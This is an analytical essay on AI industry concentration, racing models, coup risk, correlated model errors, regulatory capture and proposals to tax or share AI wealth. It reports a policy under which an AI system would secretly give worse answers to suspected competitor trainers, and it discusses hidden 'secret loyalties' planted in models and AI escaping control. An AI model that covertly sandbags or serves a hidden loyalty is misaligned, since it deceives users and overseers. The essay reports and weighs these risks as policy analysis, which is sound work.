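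Neither version describes a merger very well, because each of Gan's firms has its own compute, which disappears when the firm does. In reality a buyer would keep the chips, and a bankrupt firm's suppliers would rent them to someone else. In Gan's model, doubling the compute a firm uses for research speeds up its progress by about 41%, so a merged firm could go considerably faster. The fixed pool in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more realistic here. Fewer firms also means less risk in that model, which makes the general conclusion more credible but doesn't support Gan's particular percentages.

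A common rule works well in this model partly because firms lose little by waiting. Their discount rate is only 3% a year, and they don't consider the money they earn from customers along the way, so they are willing to spend almost nothing on research and wait nearly six years. Real firms have bills to pay, including Anthropic's large commitments for computing capacity. At a discount rate of 15% a year, which investors in a risky company might well demand, the bar under a common rule would be 1.25% a month, five times as high. A monopolist with the same investors would use the same discount rate.

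Like the sole owner in the two-firm example, Gan's common rule leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe. It also leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner. The 6% is the risk the firms would choose if they acted together, and the public might want them to go slower still.

Foreign competitors complicate the case for merging. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may avoid safety measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries won't adopt them. If all the American firms merged, the new company would still face Chinese rivals, and the US government might urge it to hurry.

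### Does one firm's restraint slow the others?

If a careful firm could slow its rivals by example, there would be less need for mergers or rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic that this can work. According to the Harris School's account of their work, competitors should respond to a firm's convincing commitment to slow down by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. But rivals have to believe the commitment, which is difficult when they can't see what the firm is doing with its chips.

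Gan finds a weaker effect. In the next table, one of three firms holds itself to a lower research share, while its two rivals, which started at 50%, choose the shares that are best for them. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe if all three had the same limit.

| One firm's limit | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | If the limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
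| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a firm that almost stops its research gets only 27% of the benefit of a common rule. Its rivals do slow down, so the two papers agree on the direction of their response when the firm's restraint is large.

Gan finds that rivals might speed up in response to a small act of restraint. When one firm slows, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with three or more firms, an extra month of lead also raises a rival's chance of winning by more than it did before, which encourages it to hurry. Rivals slow down on balance if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving firm holds apart from it, where N is the number of firms. Gan's baseline has three firms and a prize three times as large as those other holdings, so the two effects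 cancel and rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint.

This condition gives another argument for having fewer firms, because setting a good example seems to work best in a small group. With two firms, N(N − 2) is zero, so a rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With four firms, a rival slows down only if the prize is more than eight times what each survivor holds, and with five, only if it is more than fifteen times.

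Firms would struggle to keep an agreement to slow down together without enforcement. If three firms promised to keep to the common rule's research share, each would gain by breaking the promise, because a month of delay would be worth 0.25%, below the 8.3% a racing firm would need to accept the delay. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is limited.

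### When rivals restrain each other

In Gan's model, firms choose a speed once and cannot react to what they see afterward. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk losing their profits permanently. A firm's profits grow at a rate a with its own capability and shrink at a rate b with its rival's.

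If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). When the hazard from racing is below that figure, both firms find racing worth the danger, and they cannot sustain a slowdown. When the hazard is above (1 − g)a, always racing is unstable. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, because the danger it avoided would outweigh the growth it gave up. When the hazard is between the two figures, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

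In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two figures are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a firm that is slightly ahead would lose about 1.5% of its expected profits by slowing down if its rival is determined to race. Racing continues here only because neither firm trusts the other to stop.

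A merger would help most in that middle range, where a single owner would earn more by slowing both firms down. When the hazard is low, a merger would not help, because the firms already earn more when both race than when both slow down. A single owner would therefore keep racing, even at a level of risk that might horrify the public. When the hazard is high, two separate firms can hold back without merging. The benefit of concentration therefore depends on how dangerous the firms believe racing is, and they may well underestimate the danger.

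Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm can see only the systems its rival has released, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building a system and releasing it is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous. The results probably differ because the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how many precautions they take at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating, and the threat of a response discourages it. This model is more realistic on this point because frontier AI firms watch each other for years. A small group of firms should also be easier to watch than a large one.

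### When rivals wait too long

Competition can also make firms slower to release an AI system than a single owner would be. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release a new, possibly unsafe AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Private tests catch only some of the problems, whereas a release shows everyone whether the system is safe, so each firm would like the other to go first.

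Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 30% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, split between the firms that offer it. An unsafe one costs 300 in the first period, split the same way, and then leaves the market. If one firm is going to release now, its rival can expect 25 from doing the same. The rival could instead wait and join in the second period only if the system has proved safe. If the early firm would then keep 60% of customers, waiting is worth 70% of 40, or 28, so the rival waits. If the early firm would keep 70%, waiting is worth only 21, so this modest increase in the advantage of being first is enough to make the rival rush.

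Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition on when firms release a technology depends on how dangerous it is. At lower levels of danger, firms may release too early because each wants the larger market share. At higher levels, they may hold back more than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes. At higher levels still, no firm releases early, with or without competition. In some cases a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, and both would have waited if either had been confident that the other would.

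A merger would therefore slow releases in some circumstances and speed them up in others. Where it would speed them up, the competing firms are too slow only in the sense that releasing sooner would raise their joint profits. Choi and colleagues generally find that when the harm to society from an unsafe system is large, society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, a merger that sped up releases would harm the public by removing the delay that competition causes.

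The number of firms also matters less here than how similar their systems are. If the systems are alike, a firm whose system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, which means it will face a competitor later. Winning customers early is then more valuable. If the few remaining firms in a market all use similar methods, they could race harder than firms in a market with more variety.

This model applies better to ordinary accidents than to the worst catastrophes, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If a rival's mistake ended the race for everyone, no firm could learn from it. Firms would then lose their main reason to let someone else go first, but they would still feel pressure to be early.

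## The case that concentrated ownership is itself the danger

The models in which fewer firms mean less risk leave out what the surviving firm might do with its position. People who fear concentration worry most about this, because anyone with sole control of the most capable AI could take power over everyone else even if the technology worked as intended.

### Seizing power with AI

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. A president who wanted to cancel an election would need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out the orders and engineers to keep the power stations running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do all this work, refusing would achieve much less, because whoever controlled the systems and the chips they ran on could act without anyone else's consent.

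Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to think that a single project would make such a coup easier. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself. Someone inside could also give the systems a secret loyalty (a hidden tendency to serve one person or group) with less risk of discovery, because few independent experts would know enough to find it. And the project would work more closely with the government than several firms could, if only because the president's time is limited.

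Katzke and Futerman (2024) also warn of concentrated power in *The Manhattan Trap*, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Those who want the United States to build it first expect it to overwhelm any foreign military. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than elections and courts could check. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret. Their argument only works against people who expect such a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason both to fear a coup and to race.

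Those who prefer fewer firms can answer that having several firms does not guarantee a balance of power. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a firm with a lead of a few months might outgrow all its rivals, and with more firms, more groups could try to exploit such a lead. Forethought itself accepts that racing raises the risk of a coup, because safeguards take time to build. Adding firms therefore raises this risk in some ways and lowers it in others.

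Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leading firm's power without changing the number of firms. Outsiders could oversee how the leading firm trains and uses its systems. The government could require it to offer customers cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one.

Ownership of AI chips is still spread well beyond a single project, but control within the firms is much more concentrated, because founders hold most of the shareholder votes at Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent. Another firm with the same voting structure would give only a few more people the power to direct the most capable systems.

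### When several firms make the same mistake

Concentration could also spread errors. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on one firm's AI, a single flaw could disable all of them at once. If they used AI from several firms, the flaw might affect only some of them, and competitors would have the skill and a commercial reason to expose it.

The table compares one firm with five, assuming each firm's system has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. Where half the risk is shared, there is a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all five systems, and flaws specific to each system bring its total risk to 10%.

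| Firms | How flaws occur | At least one system fails | Every system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | independently | 41% | 0.001% |
| 5 | half the risk is shared | 28% | 5% |
| 5 | always together | 10% | 10% |

If each of the five systems independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one fails is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), while the chance that all five fail is only one in 100,000.

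Whether five firms are safer than one depends on how much damage a single failure can do. If people can switch to another system when one fails, they are in serious trouble only when every system fails, so five independent firms are far safer. But if one system that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe by itself, five independent firms would be about four times as dangerous as one. This is why extra firms raise the total risk in Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each firm. Nobody knows whether a working system at another firm could help contain the escaped one.

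Firms that make the same mistakes add less protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Across 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

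Sharing a developer explained little of this agreement. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics such as accuracy, it added about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competing frontier firms may therefore offer less variety than one would expect from their number.

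*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the chances of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors moved exactly together. The paper suggests that this happens because the models learn from much of the same internet text and their developers train them in similar ways. But these correlations probably exaggerate the models' shared flaws, because an unexpected outcome adds to the errors of all three. If three good forecasters each gave an event a 10% chance and it then happened, they would all miss by the same amount.

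Shared errors could also weaken the checks that rivals provide. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This matters if firms rely on one AI system to inspect another.

Kim and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects hiring. They used language models to rank real CVs for imaginary employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors.

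In theory, variety can also be valuable even when it makes each decision less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that society can be worse off when decision-makers all use the same scoring system, even if each thinks it the best available, than when they use noisier, independent judgements. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which describes their result, also cites later work in which shared systems help some applicants find suitable matches but make outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

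None of these studies measured loss of control, and models that give the same wrong answers in an exam might still become dangerous for different reasons. If models share dangerous flaws in the same way, both sides of the argument are somewhat weaker, because going from one firm to five would give people less protection against all models failing together and would also add fewer separate chances of disaster.

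### Who writes the rules

A dominant firm may also gain influence over the government that is supposed to restrain it. Regulatory capture occurs when the rules come to serve companies rather than the public. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) cites the American telegraph as a warning. Western Union bought its competitors and defended its dominance as necessary for a national network. In 1883, a critic complained that sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England, about a third of the American price per word. Regulators occasionally tried to encourage competition, but some of their measures strengthened Western Union instead.

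Frazier also argues that heavy regulation can protect large firms from competition. He says that in the drug industry, long trials and uncertain reviews keep out new companies, while established ones live on the profits from older products. A strict rule on AI research could also keep out new companies if only the largest firms could afford to comply.

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before AI companies become too powerful to regulate. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarizes their argument, then rejects it. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. AI may qualify because training a leading model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs little. The leading company also benefits from its users' data. If governments wait, a single entrenched company may oppose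 regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore suggest that governments consider regulating prices, funding competitors or imposing democratic governance on AI companies.

Goldstein and Salib reply that other developers can match the best models about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also argue that user data now matters less because progress depends more on virtual environments where models practise difficult tasks. Some market power may even be useful, since the hope of high profits encourages companies to innovate.

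Goldstein and Salib make a good case that customers will continue to have a choice, and the OECD counts a growing number of developers, which supports their case. But a company can have great political influence without a monopoly on sales.

The telegraph and drug industries can show how capture happens, but not how much influence AI firms have gained. The White House Accord that six companies signed is more direct evidence of that influence. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says only that turning their commitments into law "may make sense" over time. A critic of concentration might say the industry is writing its own rules, but a supporter might answer that sixty companies would never have reached this agreement.

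Competition law complicates such agreements, because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also fix prices. Gan notes that lawyers have already warned of possible antitrust problems with the accord's meetings. US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying work on joint standards, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition instead of banning the work outright. Gan would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that exempting the first kind from antitrust law would be harmless.

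Having more firms would not necessarily end capture, because companies can lobby together through trade associations. Frazier also concedes that more frontier firms may make loss of control and theft of models more likely. He accepts this because he thinks concentration guarantees stagnation and capture, whereas the dangers of new technology are only possible. But a possible catastrophe can be worse than a certain period of high prices and slow progress. Two historical examples also cannot establish that stagnation is certain.

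### One Western project or several

Forethought weighs these dangers against the benefits of combining all Western AGI development into one project. The project would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when companies inspect each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible or try to win customers with safer products.

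Combining the West's compute in one project could reduce or increase the risks of a race with China. It could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when systems became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause.

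The effect on security is similarly uncertain. Thieves would have fewer organisations to attack, and the project could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target and might face serious attacks earlier. If the project grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give thieves more ways in than several smaller projects would. The government could also require or provide strong security at separate companies. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger reason to try.

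Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would help, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power so much. This judgement depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, so a merger could reduce that chance by at most 10 percentage points. In Gan's baseline, going from three racing firms to one careful decision-maker lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Someone who believed Gan's illustrative figures could reasonably accept a much larger risk of dictatorship than someone who believed Forethought's.

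Forethought lists other ways its argument could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow competing firms, or separate companies might be impossible to secure. China might have too little compute to respond to a merger, in which case the merger would widen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race. Forethought also thinks that the difference between a well-run project and a badly run one is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

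It argues that a merger is not inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice its training cost, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also work closely with AI companies through defence contracts and partnerships without merging them.

### Would public control remove the danger?

A government that owned the merged project might be more careful than the private owner in the two-firm example, who ignored harm to the public, because a democratic government has to answer to the people who would suffer. Public ownership could reduce the risk of an accident, but it would also put AI under the same control as the police and the armed forces. The danger of a coup would then come from the officials in charge of the project instead of the company's owners.

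Forethought considers several ways to limit those officials' power. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It could publish its assessments of what the systems could do and how dangerous they were, and the law could forbid it to advertise, lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought thinks these checks would be weaker than competition, because a company that stops competing loses customers, while a government can change its policy. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed strong enough to stop a project that had become very powerful from ignoring the rules.

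A stricter design would limit the project to safety tests and pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The public would then have wide access to advanced AI while one organisation controlled the most dangerous stage of development. But that organisation would still have the most capable models first, so the people in charge of it might misuse them before anyone else could respond.

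Several countries could also share control. A Forethought podcast discusses a project modelled on Intelsat, which governments created to run communications satellites. The project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Dividing the votes among governments would make it harder for any one of them to use legal means to misuse the project. The country that hosted the data centres could still seize them, so the design would need to make the chips unusable without the other members' consent.

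Katzke and Futerman would prefer governments to agree not to build superintelligence. They think each country would race only if it expected the others to race. Expectations similarly decide whether two firms slow down in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could enforce such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference now seems doubtful, since companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop more capable systems.

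### Sharing knowledge instead of merging

Sharing research could in principle slow a race without putting one organisation in charge. Gan imagines that every firm immediately publishes its findings about how to make AI more capable. They would then all work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability together.

Suppose three firms share their findings in this way, and one of them does enough extra research to bring everyone's arrival forward by a month. Its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three, because its rivals arrive a month earlier too. It gets its own money a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. But it has also made all three firms' systems more dangerous, so it now bears the full increase in the industry's hazard, V. It therefore prefers to wait whenever

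**V ≥ r**

This is the same bar as under a common rule, so the firms would slow to the same pace.

Gan's model, in which sharing slows research down, leaves out the faster progress that scientists usually gain from sharing their work. In the model, three firms that each spend half of their compute on research advance no faster if they share their findings than if they keep everything secret. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating each other's work, so they could reach dangerous capabilities sooner if something else, such as a foreign competitor, kept them racing.

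Gan gives three reasons real publication would fall short of this ideal. Firms publish late, which leaves them with a lead. At Gan's baseline contest sensitivity, a firm that kept its findings secret for six months could raise its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 44%. Firms also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to do more of it. And published findings reach foreign rivals, whose response the model leaves out. Limiting publication to domestic firms would reduce that problem, but only if they could keep the findings from leaking abroad.

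Each firm would also gain by reading its rivals' findings while hiding its own. A government would therefore have to require publication and detect firms that broke the rule, which might be as hard as limiting research directly. Publishing only safety research would be easier to defend, but firms would still have the same reason to race toward more capable systems.

Others argue for openness because outsiders find mistakes that a firm misses. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski writes that "Safety is error correction" and argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find faults. If a few private companies decide who may study the most capable AI, which he calls a "permissioned frontier", they also decide which of their mistakes outsiders can look for.

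Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen its system's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the problem was that the company assumed it was entitled to make such a decision. The episode also supports his point about error correction, because outside criticism changed the policy, and Anthropic might have kept it if nobody outside the company had learned of it.

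The comparison with aviation works best for faults that first appear in small accidents. Investigators can study a crash and make the next aircraft safer, but people might not get another chance after losing control of a very powerful AI. Wide access can also help attackers, and Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. His argument is therefore stronger for giving qualified researchers access than for publishing every model.

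Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which universities and companies would share large amounts of compute and state-of-the-art models. Scientists could then study advanced AI without joining a frontier firm. He admits that the commons could not match the largest firms' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas those firms had overlooked, including new alignment techniques. The commons' effect on racing would depend on whether it put safety first, as with the government-backed project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

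## The case for taxing and sharing AI wealth

A public research commons would need money, and an obvious source is the companies that get rich from AI. Proposals to tax those companies, or to have them give money away, have three aims: to share the gains with people who own no AI shares, to give the public a say in what the companies do, and to make winning the race less valuable so that firms have less reason to hurry. Most of the main proposals have the first or second aim. Only one, by the economists Naudé and Dimitri, began as a way to make a race less dangerous.

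### A pledge to give away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Firms would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed. A separate organisation would spend the money to benefit people around the world.

The pledge measures a firm's pre-tax profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like an income tax with four brackets. A firm would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. The table applies these rates to firms of different sizes.

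| Profits as a share of gross world product | Amount owed, as a share of gross world product | Fraction of profits given away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34% |

The world now produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a firm would owe nothing on at least its first $100 billion of annual profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 was $81 billion, which is below that level even before subtracting costs. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

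They offered these rates as an illustration, but chose the general design carefully. A firm would always keep more money if it earned more, and the amount owed would never jump, so it would have little reason to hold its profits down. Because the brackets are tied to world output, ordinary economic growth would not push firms into them. The small payments in the second bracket would test the system before firms owed large sums.

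A firm might agree because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Because success is unlikely and decades away, they put the expected cost today at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous American company gave in 2015. They argued that directors could lawfully sign, since US courts judge such a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. Signing might also help the firm attract staff who care about its conduct, and might make governments less inclined to seize it or tax it heavily.

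The promise would become much more expensive as a firm pulled ahead, giving the firm a strong reason to escape it. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms would use contractual loopholes or creative accounting, or refuse to pay. They thought careful drafting could solve only part of the problem.

Their main aims were to support people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality, and smooth the transition to advanced AI. They also feared that a few shareholders could gain lasting political power. They did not aim to slow a race, although the 2019 paper suggests that sharing the money internationally could make countries less hostile as they compete for AI's benefits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack used Armstrong and colleagues' model to argue that the pledge could also make firms more careful, because they would have less to lose if another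 firm won the race. They found this surprising because the original proposal was about fairness.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes might be better overall. But a pledge only needs individual firms to agree, whereas a tax needs a political majority. A pledge could also send money abroad, while most taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. If a government later introduced a heavy tax, the pledge could reduce what a firm owed so that it didn't pay twice.

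*Democratising AI* (2023) calls the pledge a middle way and gives another reason to share AI profits: they depend partly on the writing, art and other work that developers use to train their models. On this view, people have a claim to some of the money even if AI never takes their jobs.

### A tax on winning

Naudé and Dimitri argued in 2020 that governments could make a race to build AGI less dangerous by taxing the winner. In their model, each firm pays to compete whether or not it wins. It tries to get the best possible chance of winning, but will not spend so much that it expects to lose money. Its chance of winning is

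a × its own spending ÷ (b + its own spending + its rival's spending),

where a is the highest chance its technology could ever give it, and b measures how difficult the research is. Even a firm with no rival might therefore fail.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a is 0.8 and b is 20. A firm with no active rival would spend 60. That would give it a 60% chance of success, so its expected winnings would equal its spending. A weaker rival with an a of 0.7 would stay out, because once the leader had spent 60, the rival would expect to lose money whatever it spent. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that only the strongest teams would compete, perhaps half a dozen in the world.

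A tax on the prize would reduce the amount that the leading firm could spend and still break even:

| Tax on the prize | The leader spends | Chance that it builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60% |
| 25% | 40 | 53% |
| 50% | 20 | 40% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

The tax has this effect because it takes part of the prize without refunding any of what the firm spent to win it.

Naudé and Dimitri would set a winner's tax rate by how dangerous the government judged its system to be, from a low rate for a safe system up to 100% for the most dangerous. That makes their proposal closer to a fine for danger than a tax on wealth. The government would have to judge how dangerous a system was, and firms would have to predict that judgement when they decided what to build. The worst kind of catastrophe might also leave the government with nothing to tax.

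The model also does not cover safety, as Bova and colleagues point out, although this recommendation suggests that it does. Firms in the model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, so it can show that a tax makes AGI less likely but not that it makes AGI safer. Naudé and Dimitri rely on Armstrong and colleagues for the link between competition and danger.

Naudé and Dimitri would combine the tax with public procurement, in which a government pays firms to develop AI that meets its conditions, which could include limits on a system's autonomy. Procurement could also bring competing firms into joint projects. They accepted that this would in essence nationalise AGI, so it would carry the risks of putting one government in charge.

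Naudé and Dimitri also wanted governments to offer a second prize for advanced systems that fall short of AGI. In their model, however, this prize has the opposite effect to a tax, because a firm that expects a reward for partial success spends more, which also makes AGI more likely. They hoped that the higher spending would keep weaker teams out of the race and that governments could steer the teams that remained.

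Firms might avoid a national tax by moving their profits abroad. Naudé and Dimitri thought that countries would eventually have to coordinate, but that this was not urgent because only a few countries did most of the advanced research.

### Taking half of the shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. The bill would create one through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, collected in shares.

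Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. A company that later issued more shares, even to pay its staff, would owe the Treasury an equal number.

The Treasury would receive a proportional share of every class of stock, including those with extra votes. If Anthropic's new shares carried votes in the same proportion as the old ones, the founders' share of the votes would fall from about 61% to about 30%. The Treasury's half of the company would be worth about $700 billion at the price at which Anthropic went public.

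The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts income from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The tax would therefore cover owners of compute as well as frontier AI firms.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company such as Google to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and only the AI business would pay the tax. According to a summary of the Act, companies would have 90 days after it passes to separate, and rules would aim to stop them from escaping the tax by moving abroad. Separation might weaken one reason for caution, since the new AI company would not have a large older business to lose in a catastrophe.

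A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies they oversaw or have worked for one in the previous two years.

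The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors could lawfully pursue the commission's goals of worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so cost the company money. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could generally block a shareholder resolution but would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

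The fund would own half of every large American AI company, so it would be a common owner of the kind that might make a race less intense. But the bill would bar the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how competitors behave. Voting for every firm to slow down together would probably break this rule. The commission could still press each company separately to take more care.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, or about $350 billion, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Split equally among roughly 340 million people, $350 billion comes to just over $1,000 each. Sanders promises initial payments of about that size, which would leave almost nothing for the other needs.

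The early payments might also be hard to fund. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make them. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit. A company must pay its other shareholders the same dividend, so a 5% payout from Anthropic would cost it about $70 billion a year, most of its annualised revenue. If share prices fell, taxpayers would not lose money they had invested, but their payments would shrink. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

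Sanders gives two main reasons for the tax. The first is that AI depends on knowledge and creative work that belong to everyone. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, treats AI as a public resource whose wealth the public should share. The second is that the public should be able to stop decisions that would hurt them, such as eliminating large numbers of jobs. That helps explain why he wants voting shares and not just money. He also considers the companies' stock far more valuable than their profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*.

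The fund's main provisions set no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such limits in a separate bill, which they announced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

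Neither bill was likely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce them.

### What AI companies and the president support

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, including people who own no investments. But when Sanders met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, they remained far apart on the size of the public's stake, according to the Associated Press. Sanders complained that people like Altman and President Trump might offer the public 5% of profits to buy its support. Owning half of the shares would give the public half of all dividends, as well as votes.

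Anthropic has also suggested national funds that hold stakes in AI. The findings in Sanders's bill quote the company as saying that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share wealth. This implies some public influence over companies but is not an endorsement of giving up half their shares.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that fast growth should create a tax base for shared prosperity. He thought many people would probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. He also mentioned accounts that would give everyone some capital. Amodei linked these taxes to job losses, not to the speed of AI development.

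Trump has supported public stakes in more general terms. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public, which would become "a partner", but he did not say how much the public would own or who would vote the shares. He had already ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, and his government has bought into companies including the chipmaker Intel, as Zuckerman (2026) describes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

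The US government already spends more than it collects, so economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to create a fund. That is a good objection to buying shares, but it doesn't apply to a tax that companies pay in shares.

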